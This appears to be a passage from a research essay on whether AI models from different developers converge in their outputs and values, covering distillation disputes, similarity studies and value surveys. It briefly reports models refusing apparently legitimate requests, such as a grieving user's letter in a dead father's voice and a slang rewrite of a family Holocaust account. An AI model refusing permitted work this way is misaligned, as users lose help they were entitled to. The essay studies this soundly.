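In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out on X that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations political and noted that a model's output has no copyright.

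Xian is right about Fable 5. Two weeks is far too short to train such a model from scratch, though it might be enough to add some data to the last stages. But Xian's point does not address the older Claude models that Anthropic had already named in February. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, an earlier line of Claude models. The attempt on Fable that the report describes in detail was Zhipu's.

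The US government repeated the Fable 5 claim anyway. On September 8, the joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six companies of distilling from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, which is a much stronger claim than that distillation took place, and it gives little evidence for this. Some details also look wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released both months before GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 existed. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind.

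The advisory's lists of what the companies took are still useful because they are broader than Anthropic's. The list for DeepSeek includes legal work, creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities", and the one for Alibaba includes customer-service dialogue. Coaching is probably the closest item to the question about quitting a job. The advisory gives no volumes, so coaching could have been a major target or only a few thousand prompts.

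China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry says that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The article doesn't name these companies, but one documented case is OLMo 3, an American model openly trained on a Chinese model's answers. Reuters reports that in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

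The two governments agree, in effect, that distillation across borders happens, but they disagree about its scale, its legality and how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several factors. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improves a model. Measuring a campaign's effect on the model's values would be harder still, and none of these parties has tried.

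So far, the American response has relied mainly on warnings and cooperation. In an April memo, the White House promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The September advisory recommends better detection, more intelligence sharing between companies, and subtle changes to the answers that suspected distillers receive. Anthropic has made Claude summarise its internal reasoning, so that copied transcripts are less useful for training. This protects Claude's methods more than its values, since any customer can read its advice about a job in the final answer.

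### The largest closed developers

Almost nothing is public about what the largest American developers share with one another. All the accusations described above concern Chinese companies, partly because those are the cases American companies have looked for and chosen to publish. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems on Claude without permission. These terms probably discourage developers from training on each other's output, but they also give any developer that does so a reason to keep quiet, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either way.

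Closed developers may share data sources without copying each other's models. Several have bought human annotations from the same contractors, such as Scale AI, which also supplied annotators for HelpSteer2. The annotators' judgements may still differ between clients, because each client writes its own instructions and may get different workers. But if the same people label data for two companies, some of their leanings could reach both, possibly without either company knowing.

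Distinctive copied phrases or errors in two closed models' answers can sometimes support the inference that one model learned from the other, but general likeness cannot. In the argument about value monoculture, sharing explains why models are alike, so it would be circular to use their likeness as proof of sharing.

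## Whether models from different developers give the same answers

The second premise is that models from different developers have similar values. Most research on similarity between models is broader and tests whether they give similar answers to questions that have many good answers.

### Open-ended requests and the Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues took about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4, such as asking for a joke about electric vehicles or how to invest 60,000 euros. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and report on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness in word choice.

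The researchers compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some answers also shared wording. In short descriptions of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and other identical phrases.

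The study's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models gave 1,250 answers, which formed two visible clusters on a two-dimensional plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also checked how well automatic scores match human opinion, which matters because developers train models on such scores. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and each of 500 pairs of answers, then compared these ratings with scores from reward models, AI judges and ordinary language models. The scores matched human opinion less well when answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them, as with the question of whether to quit a secure job. Some of this drop is expected, because there is less difference to measure between answers of similar quality. The researchers did not test whether AI judges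 prefer the most common answers.

### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know how high two different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Those pairs mostly answered different requests, so one text might introduce an invented religion while the other explained what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than that, whoever wrote them. In the current version of the paper, they describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

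Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, propose a stricter baseline of two answers to the same request that express different ideas. For example, one might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. These answers get a fairly high score just because both are short English metaphors about time.

They measured this baseline on answers from 43 of the original study's models. For 50 requests, they clustered the answers by embedding and paired answers from different clusters. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer from its text alone, then paired answers with different labels.

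| Pairs of answers to the same request | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by clustering | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Any two answers from one model, in the original study | Not given | 81% | 61% |

Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from the responses answering the same question. The original study's pairs pass the threshold 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so some effect remains. But each of those pairs came from a single model, so the remaining effect is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different developers' models are alike. The lowest average between different models is 0.71, about the level of two different ideas.

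The labels are more informative than the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of those from the 43 older models. Weaving, which had been described as the second cluster, appeared in only 13.6% of the new metaphors and 3.3% of the older ones. The original description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers are at least as concentrated as it implied, with one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Much of the variety in the new data came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river.

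Time was also a topic that favoured finding similar answers. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, it produced the least variety within each model and the third least across all models together. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it very often too. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected AI had written most of the answers, so they did not use them as a baseline.

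Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute Jiang and colleagues' view that the remedy has to come from changes in training. Jiang and colleagues had tried one sampling method meant to increase variety, and most of the repetition remained. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one method rules out very little. They got more varied text by rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective rewordings. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and many more answers had no identifiable idea.

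### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In one test, participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even when the comparison included only one model from each of seven developers. Because the answers were lists of words or short ideas, a shared writing style can explain little of this similarity.

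Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave 23 models from five open-weight families 390 prompts, in 13 languages, that volunteers had already answered for an open dataset. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for two different people. The average was at least 0.717 for every pair of families. Basque was the only language in which the people's answers were more alike than the models', but the models handle Basque poorly, and incoherent text lowers the similarity score.

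The gap between 0.750 and 0.657 is the most direct response available to the missing-baseline objection, but it has weaknesses. Each prompt had only about three human answers. The models also wrote about four times as much as people did, and longer answers may overlap more in content. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers barely changed, but they did not repeat this check for pairs of different models. They also tested no closed models.

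It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance (1 minus similarity) between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on requests from the Artificial Hivemind study.

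*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fall in embedding distance among 15 open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. But across its 25 measures, which covered features such as vocabulary, grammar and layout, differences between models changed clearly on 21 and grew on 14. A sentence-by-sentence comparison of content showed models moving about 10% further apart. This comparison also matched human judgements of meaning better than the whole-text embedding score did, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42. Models seem to be converging on the general content of an answer while differing more in details and wording.

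### The One-Word Census

Asking models for a single word and checking whether the words match avoids disputes over similarity scores. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 prompts to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each. Most prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants and counted everything else as a different answer.

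Each answer gets a surprisal score, measured in bits, which is higher the less often other models give that answer:

surprisal = −log₂((n + 1) / (N + V))

Here n is the number of times other models gave the answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers. Because 1 is added to n, an answer that no other model gave gets a high but finite score.

For the prompt "Pick a word", the models gave 816 valid answers, which included 122 different words. They said "serendipity" 372 times and "apple" 44 times. If a new model from outside the census says "serendipity", the answer's surprisal is −log₂(373/938), or about 1.3 bits. For "apple" it is −log₂(45/938), or about 4.4 bits, and for a word that no model gave it is about 9.9 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are typically half as likely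 to come from other models.

The models often gave the same answer. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Even when the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". When models did not give the most common answer, they often agreed on the second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. The instruction to answer in one word did not cause this agreement, because oak was just as common when the models could answer at any length.

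Word frequency explains little of the agreement. The answer the models gave most often was also the most widely used word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. For instance, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models gave it in only 4 of their 828 answers for vegetables.

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using published lists of the first example that came to mind. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. For trees, 31% of the people named oak first. The comparison is rough, since the people were American students in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap. One of the two exceptions was countries, where 66%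 of the people named the United States and the models hardly ever did.

The most conventional models were heavily trained assistants from large developers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00 bits, and other Claude models, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were close behind. Models from the leading American developers averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese developers averaged 1.59, so the two groups were about equally conventional. Models tuned to play characters or released by hobbyist communities averaged 2.50. The highest score was 5.30, for Microsoft's small model Phi-4. Some of the unusual models' scores were due to random variation, since several of these models moved much closer to the rest when Parikh turned the randomness down.

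### Trends by developer

The table shows how the scores changed within six model families. A lower score means more conventional answers.

| Family | Early model | Later model | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 | Uneven fall |
| Gemini (Google) | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.8 Flash: 1.20 | Clear fall |
| Grok (xAI) | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.7: 1.20 | Fall, then flat |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | Largest 3.8 model: 1.20 | Fall |
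| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V4 Pro: 1.81 | No steady trend |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 | Fall to 1.00, then a partial reversal |

Claude models became more conventional until Opus 4.5 and stayed close to that level through Opus 4.8. Several later models then moved away from the common answers, with scores of 1.76 for Fable 5, 1.67 for Opus 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all stayed between 1.19 and 1.35. More randomness alone doesn't explain the change, because Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. Mango was also the usual second choice after apple, so even this departure was partly shared.

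These trends mix small models with large ones, and developers have not released the same sizes each time. When Parikh compared models only with others of a similar tier, the overall decline across the six families was too weak to distinguish from chance. The decline persisted in GPT, Grok, Gemini's Flash models and the largest Qwen models.

A developer's later training choices can make a large difference. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, yet they scored 1.61 and 3.23, a gap that would be hard to explain if conformity came entirely from pretraining.

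### When the common answers appear in training

Some open developers release a copy of a model after each stage of training, so Parikh could test when the common answers appear. All three models below come from Ai2, the institute that made the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 data mixtures. The scores are again in bits.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training (DPO) | After reinforcement learning |
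|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning made by far the largest difference, partly because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities the base models gave to about six leading answers in each category. These models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have made the models settle on answers to which they already gave a higher probability.

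The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but the fine-tuned version did so 14% of the time. Preference training then cut this to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. The fine-tuning data included output from a simulated random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This suggests how a quirk in model-written data could reach a new model, though Parikh did not retrain the model without those examples to test this. The two smaller models never produced "serendipity" at any stage.

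Preference training may matter more for longer answers. Qiu and colleagues followed an OLMo 3 model and a Tülu 3 model through the same training stages and measured the embedding distance between their answers to open-ended requests. The distance fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The two models also became more alike in the sentence-by-sentence comparison and the measures of shared wording. The census result therefore does not rule out shared preference data as a cause of similarity. But both of Qiu and colleagues' models come from the same institute, so their findings are weak evidence about models from different developers.

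### From favourite trees to values

The census is the strongest evidence that models from different developers give the same answers, because checking whether two words match takes no judgment. Comparisons with people support the same conclusion for longer answers, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. Three assistants asked for a metaphor about time will probably all compare it to a river.

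This is very weak evidence about values, because a model can name an oak without giving up anything that matters to anyone, whereas advice about a secure job has to put either freedom or security first. Two models could agree on every tree, tool and vegetable in the census and still give opposite advice. The prompt closest to values, "Name a virtue", produced some of the weakest agreement in the census, with honesty at just 23%. Even a unanimous answer would not have shown what the models would do when honesty conflicts with kindness.

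Similarity scores for longer texts have a related problem. Advice to quit a secure job and advice to stay in it cover similar subjects, so the two could easily score above 0.7 despite putting opposite values first. Two answers that both put security first could also score low because their wording and layout differ.

The choice of questions is another limitation. Jiang and colleagues labelled 58% of their requests as creative writing, 4.1% as personal advice and only 2.3% as value-laden, and some requests had several labels. An average over these requests mostly reflects how models write stories, slogans and explanations. To find out whether models share values, researchers have to make them choose between things that people care about and compare the choices.

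## Whether models from different developers hold the same values

Researchers measure a model's values by giving it questionnaires written for people, making it choose between two options, or posing a dilemma and identifying which value its answer favours. Each method can give misleading results, and some of the conflict between studies comes from their methods rather than the models.

Questionnaires are useful because thousands of people have already answered them. But a model has no children or country, so its rating of a statement about raising children to be loyal to their country may poorly predict the advice it would give a parent. Some models also refuse to answer the most contentious items, where models might differ most.

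Forced choices are easy to count, and they produce a complete ranking even if the model has no real preference or would normally tell the user that it depends.

Tests that pose dilemmas come closest to how people use these systems. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) uses dilemmas on the theory that the values a model puts first could give early warning of risky behaviour. The weak point of these tests is that a rater, usually another language model, has to label the value each answer expresses. Advice to leave a secure job, for example, might express a high regard for freedom or just confidence in the user's savings.

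### Surveys written for people

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten American and ten Chinese models. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other has 19 items on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Each model answered 20 times, and the researchers compared its average answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first questionnaire and 5,000 for the second, split between China and the United States.

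They rescaled the answers so that a habit of giving high marks would not count, then calculated a similarity score that can fall to −1 for opposite patterns. The models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, their similarity score was about 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people, and whether a model came from China or the United States changed that gap by only about 0.03. On the moral questionnaire, the model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was from China, reduced the gap only slightly.

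The main comparison leaves out some World Values Survey items, including the one on abortion, because five models refused to answer them every time. The moral questionnaire also distinguishes poorly between Chinese and American respondents. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents, although every model leaned further towards the Americans than that average did.

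These results are strong evidence against the idea that a developer's country determines its models' values. They are weaker evidence that the models share values, because two models can both be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still differ greatly from each other.

The Economist's 2026 survey compared 25 models more directly. According to a short summary by the investor Tunguz, it placed them on the World Values Survey's two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Most models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from the populations of most countries. This fits the earlier finding that people vary more than 21 models do.

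Within that corner, the models were surprisingly spread out and were not grouped by developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 were almost at the same point, while R1 and DeepSeek's later V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular scale. Grok stood apart as more traditional. Tunguz attributes the close matches to shared training data and similar annotators, and the distances to different choices later in training. That is plausible, but the map cannot show what caused the models' positions. It also reduces each model's answers to two numbers, so two models at the same point could disagree on many questions.

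Language complicates all such comparisons. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 World Values Survey items in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped by language more than by model. A model's answers in Chinese may therefore be closer to a competitor's answers in Chinese than to its own in English. Haslett and colleagues found that language had a much smaller effect, but they used far fewer items and compared models with people rather than with each other.

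### Ranking people, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* makes models choose between two prominent people, companies or countries. It covers GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its ranking of people also includes Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For countries, each model must pick the one whose growing influence it would welcome more and the one it trusts more to be a force for good. For people, the questions include which of the two the model cares about more.

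Each model compares every possible pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models can favour whichever option comes first. It gives a brief reason and then a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, the same one that turns preference pairs into reward scores, converts the choices into a strength for each name, and a final step puts the strengths on the scale used for chess ratings:

rating = 1500 + 400 × strength ÷ ln(10)

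If one country's strength is 1 higher than another's, its rating is about 174 points higher, and the model should choose it about 73% of the time. The method comes from *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues on whether AI systems have coherent values.

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report "clear differences" in whom the models favour and trust. This is only indirect evidence against a value monoculture, because two models could give honesty equal weight and still rank a politician differently if they had learned different things about that person. Two models could also both favour a company for different reasons, one for its products and the other for its treatment of staff.

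The test settings also affect the results. The models answered without extended reasoning and compared each pair only once in each order, so the result for a close pair is partly luck. The rankings leave out refusals, so if one model declines to compare two presidents and another picks one, that real difference in values does not affect either model's ranking.

### Everyday dilemmas and legal judgements

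The clearest evidence that models from different developers hold similar values comes from ordinary requests for advice. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas posted on four Reddit forums, about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. GPT-4o labelled each of the two options in a dilemma with the main value behind it, and human checkers accepted 92% of a sample of these labels. The researchers then grouped 2,288 different values into four broad ones: growth (which includes autonomy and novelty), achievement, security and connection.

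GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one option in every dilemma. For each pair of broad values, the researchers counted how often a model chose the option that served one over the other. They then calculated a score for each value by averaging its rates against the other three. A score above 50% means that the model usually favored that value.

Connection had the lowest score for all three models, and growth scored higher than security. The most common conflict on the careers forum was between stability and growth, as in the question about quitting a secure job. All three models gave growth more weight on that forum than on the women's forum, and gave security less. The three developers' models thus shared a general order of values and the way it shifted with the subject.

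There are two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. First, people rarely ask strangers for advice about friendships that are going well, so many of the friendship dilemmas may involve relationships that are going badly. Any sensible adviser would then choose against connection fairly often, and Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's. Second, the scores are averages. If two models each choose growth in 60 of 100 dilemmas, their scores match, but they may have given the same advice in as few as 20.

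Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared models with people. They asked 26 models from six developers 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how long a police traffic stop should take and how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom judged what was reasonable and the rest what was ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the people's but varied less. They also tended to favour governments and companies more, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

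An answer in minutes measures values less directly than a choice between freedom and security, because it also depends on knowing how long traffic stops usually last. Still, the lean towards governments and companies is the kind of shared error that makes a monoculture harmful.

### Scenarios chosen to divide models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, deliberately looked for disagreement between models. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. The models also rewrote each request so that the user clearly favoured one of the values. In one rewritten request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve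 IT costs.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale for each request and scored how far each answer favoured each of two values, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value, used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement, and counted 1.5 or more as high. Six models scoring 1 and six scoring 4 would just reach that threshold. If 11 models have the same score, the standard deviation can reach 1.5 only if they are at one end of the scale and the twelfth is at the other.

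Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced it among most of the models. The researchers designed these requests to be hard rather than sampling what users ask, so the figures alone do not refute the second premise. The twelve models also form 66 pairs, and in 20 of them both models come from the same developer. The counts below, which leave out near-duplicate requests, show how much models from the same developer disagreed.

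| Models compared | Scenarios with high disagreement |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 43,960 |
| Five OpenAI models | 26,295 |
| Five Claude models | 20,790 |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 21,953 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10,160 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 9,245 |

Some disagreement between developers' models is therefore ordinary variation that would exist even if every developer wanted the same values. But developers did have recognisable priorities. In the high-disagreement scenarios, ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity were more common in responses from Claude models, efficiency and professional excellence in those from OpenAI's models, and emotional depth and critical thinking in those from Gemini and Grok. When a grieving user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their dead father, three Claude models, unlike most of the other models, declined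 because it might blur boundaries.

For some values, including personal growth and wellbeing, the researchers found no clear division between developers. They also had Claude Opus 4 list the expressed values that distinguished each model from the others. This method is good at finding differences, but it would miss a priority that all 12 models shared.

An interim analysis on the Alignment Forum by a researcher who signs as Tim ranked 3,302 values for each model using the same data. Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated, so values high on one list tended to be low on the other. This is a striking result for two products with similar uses, but it comes from the 43,960 scenarios selected because models disagreed on them. Some of the values are also closer to style, so differences on them are weak evidence about whether the models share a morality. For example, Grok 4 strongly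 favours "dramatic craft" over "narrative restraint", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leans towards restraint.

Other studies found differences without selecting for them in this way. Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study in which Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim gave models the trolley problem and similar moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's decisions. Models from Meta and Mistral strongly favoured the greatest total benefit and barely changed when the researchers told them to reason differently. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes work by De Bie and colleagues, who found progressive and environmental leanings in Gemini and signs of conservative nationalism in Grok.

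Such differences do not always follow national borders. A researcher interviewed in Smith School of Business's *The culture clash with AI bots* reports that in February 2025 the French Mistral, the Chinese DeepSeek and the American Claude all stressed following rules, while other bots gave more weight to self-direction.

### What developers say they want

Published specifications might show whether developers intend these differences. *The Word on the Golem's Forehead*, an essay from the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, notes that OpenAI released its first Model Spec in May 2024 and Anthropic released Claude's full constitution in January 2026.

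The two documents are fairly close on whether a model should obey or use its own judgement. The Model Spec compares the model to a "conscientious employee", who follows instructions but can politely push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector, even when the instruction comes from Anthropic, but asks it not to undermine legitimate human oversight. The documents differ more in how they guide the model. OpenAI relies more on detailed rules and worked examples, whereas Anthropic prefers to cultivate good judgement and keeps strict rules for a few cases.

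Models can behave differently even when their guidelines are worded similarly. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models against the company's Model Spec. Claude flagged 48% of the answers as violations, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Each pair of these three models agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers.

In one case, Gemini and Claude disagreed about whether a model was right to refuse when a user asked it to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini rated the refusal acceptable because a conscientious employee may push back. Claude rated it a violation because the text belonged to the user, who had a legitimate reason for the request. Two developers could therefore adopt the Model Spec word for word and still train their models to respond in opposite ways, if one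 used Gemini as the judge and the other used Claude.

The gap between stated and actual values may be wider in China, where the government has required since 2023 that AI-generated content reflect "core socialist values". The Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested still answered more like Americans. Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* and found that some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the kinds of organisations that had documented violations.

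### The same ranking with different thresholds

Models can rank values in the same order and still give opposite advice, because a ranking doesn't show how much more one value counts than another. Suppose two models both rank freedom above security, but the first gives freedom 1.2 times as much weight and the second gives it twice as much. A user is deciding whether to leave a job, which would bring one unit of freedom and lose 1.5 units of security. The first model advises staying because it values the freedom gained at 1.2 and the security lost at 1.5. The second advises leaving because it values the same freedom at 2.

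These two models disagree only when the security at stake is between 1.2 and 2 times the freedom. If most requests fall outside that range, a study of ordinary requests will find that the models usually agree, while a study that searches for requests within the range will find that they almost always disagree. Chen and colleagues' shared ranking and Zhang and colleagues' 70,000 divisive scenarios are therefore compatible, even without considering that the two studies tested different models.

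In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) reports a small exploratory test that cost less than $20. Models from several developers mostly accepted futures in which people hand decisions over to AI, provided the gains in welfare were large enough, though they differed on how large. They disagreed more sharply about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development.

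Real models apply fixed weights less consistently than the two in the example. Tim used each model's value ranking to predict its choices in scenarios held back from the analysis. The predictions were right 88% of the time for Grok 4 but only 62% for o4-mini, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The answers of a model like o4-mini depend largely on the details of the request, which no single ranking captures well.

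The second premise therefore holds for the general direction of models' values. These are mostly secular and self-expressive, and the three models that Chen and colleagues tested put personal growth ahead of connection. The premise is much weaker for close decisions between values that all the models accept. A user with a year's savings and no dependants would probably hear similar advice about the job from every assistant. A user with the same savings and a family to support could still get different advice from a second assistant.

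## How far sharing explains the likeness

The third premise is that sharing data, judges and text makes models' values alike. The likeness could have other causes, because all developers also pretrain on much the same internet text and aim to build much the same kind of helpful assistant.

Most experiments that vary one component at a time use small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They show what effects a shared source can have, but they are only indirect evidence of its effects on ChatGPT or Claude.

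### When every candidate answer gives the same advice

As with OLMo 3's pairs, a model learns only about differences between answers from a preference dataset. Suppose a reward model scores career advice for clarity and adds an amount, w, whenever an answer recommends staying in a secure job. If both answers in a pair recommend quitting, neither score includes w, and if both recommend staying, w cancels out. Either way, every value of w fits the annotator's choice equally well, so no training method can recover w from such pairs.

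Ordinary sampling makes such pairs common. If a model recommends staying in one answer out of 25, four independent answers will include that advice only about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). The rest of the time, an annotator who values security can only pick the best argument for quitting.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta's researchers measured how often this happens. They put together 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help. Each of their 15,000 participants saw 20 of them, each with four answers: one from each end of a scale of values, a balanced one, and the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The 21 models then answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one.

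The models' English answers covered a range of values that included only 41% of people's scores. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, an average of 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and only 30% included one with survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

The 41% figure leaves out all cases where participants preferred the default Llama answer, which they did 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. The default answers mostly leaned towards self-expression, so many people seem happy with what models already offer, or at least with how it is written. Even with those cases included, a significant part of every country's sample leaned towards survival values.

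The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They told a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in view, so it can avoid repeating them. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction named no particular values, so the models could evidently already write such answers.

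To see whether this changes what a model can learn, the researchers made three versions of the PRISM dataset with the same requests but different candidate answers. GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed a target value, standing in for annotators who all held that value. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the target value more strongly than the original model. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the win rates for the larger model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

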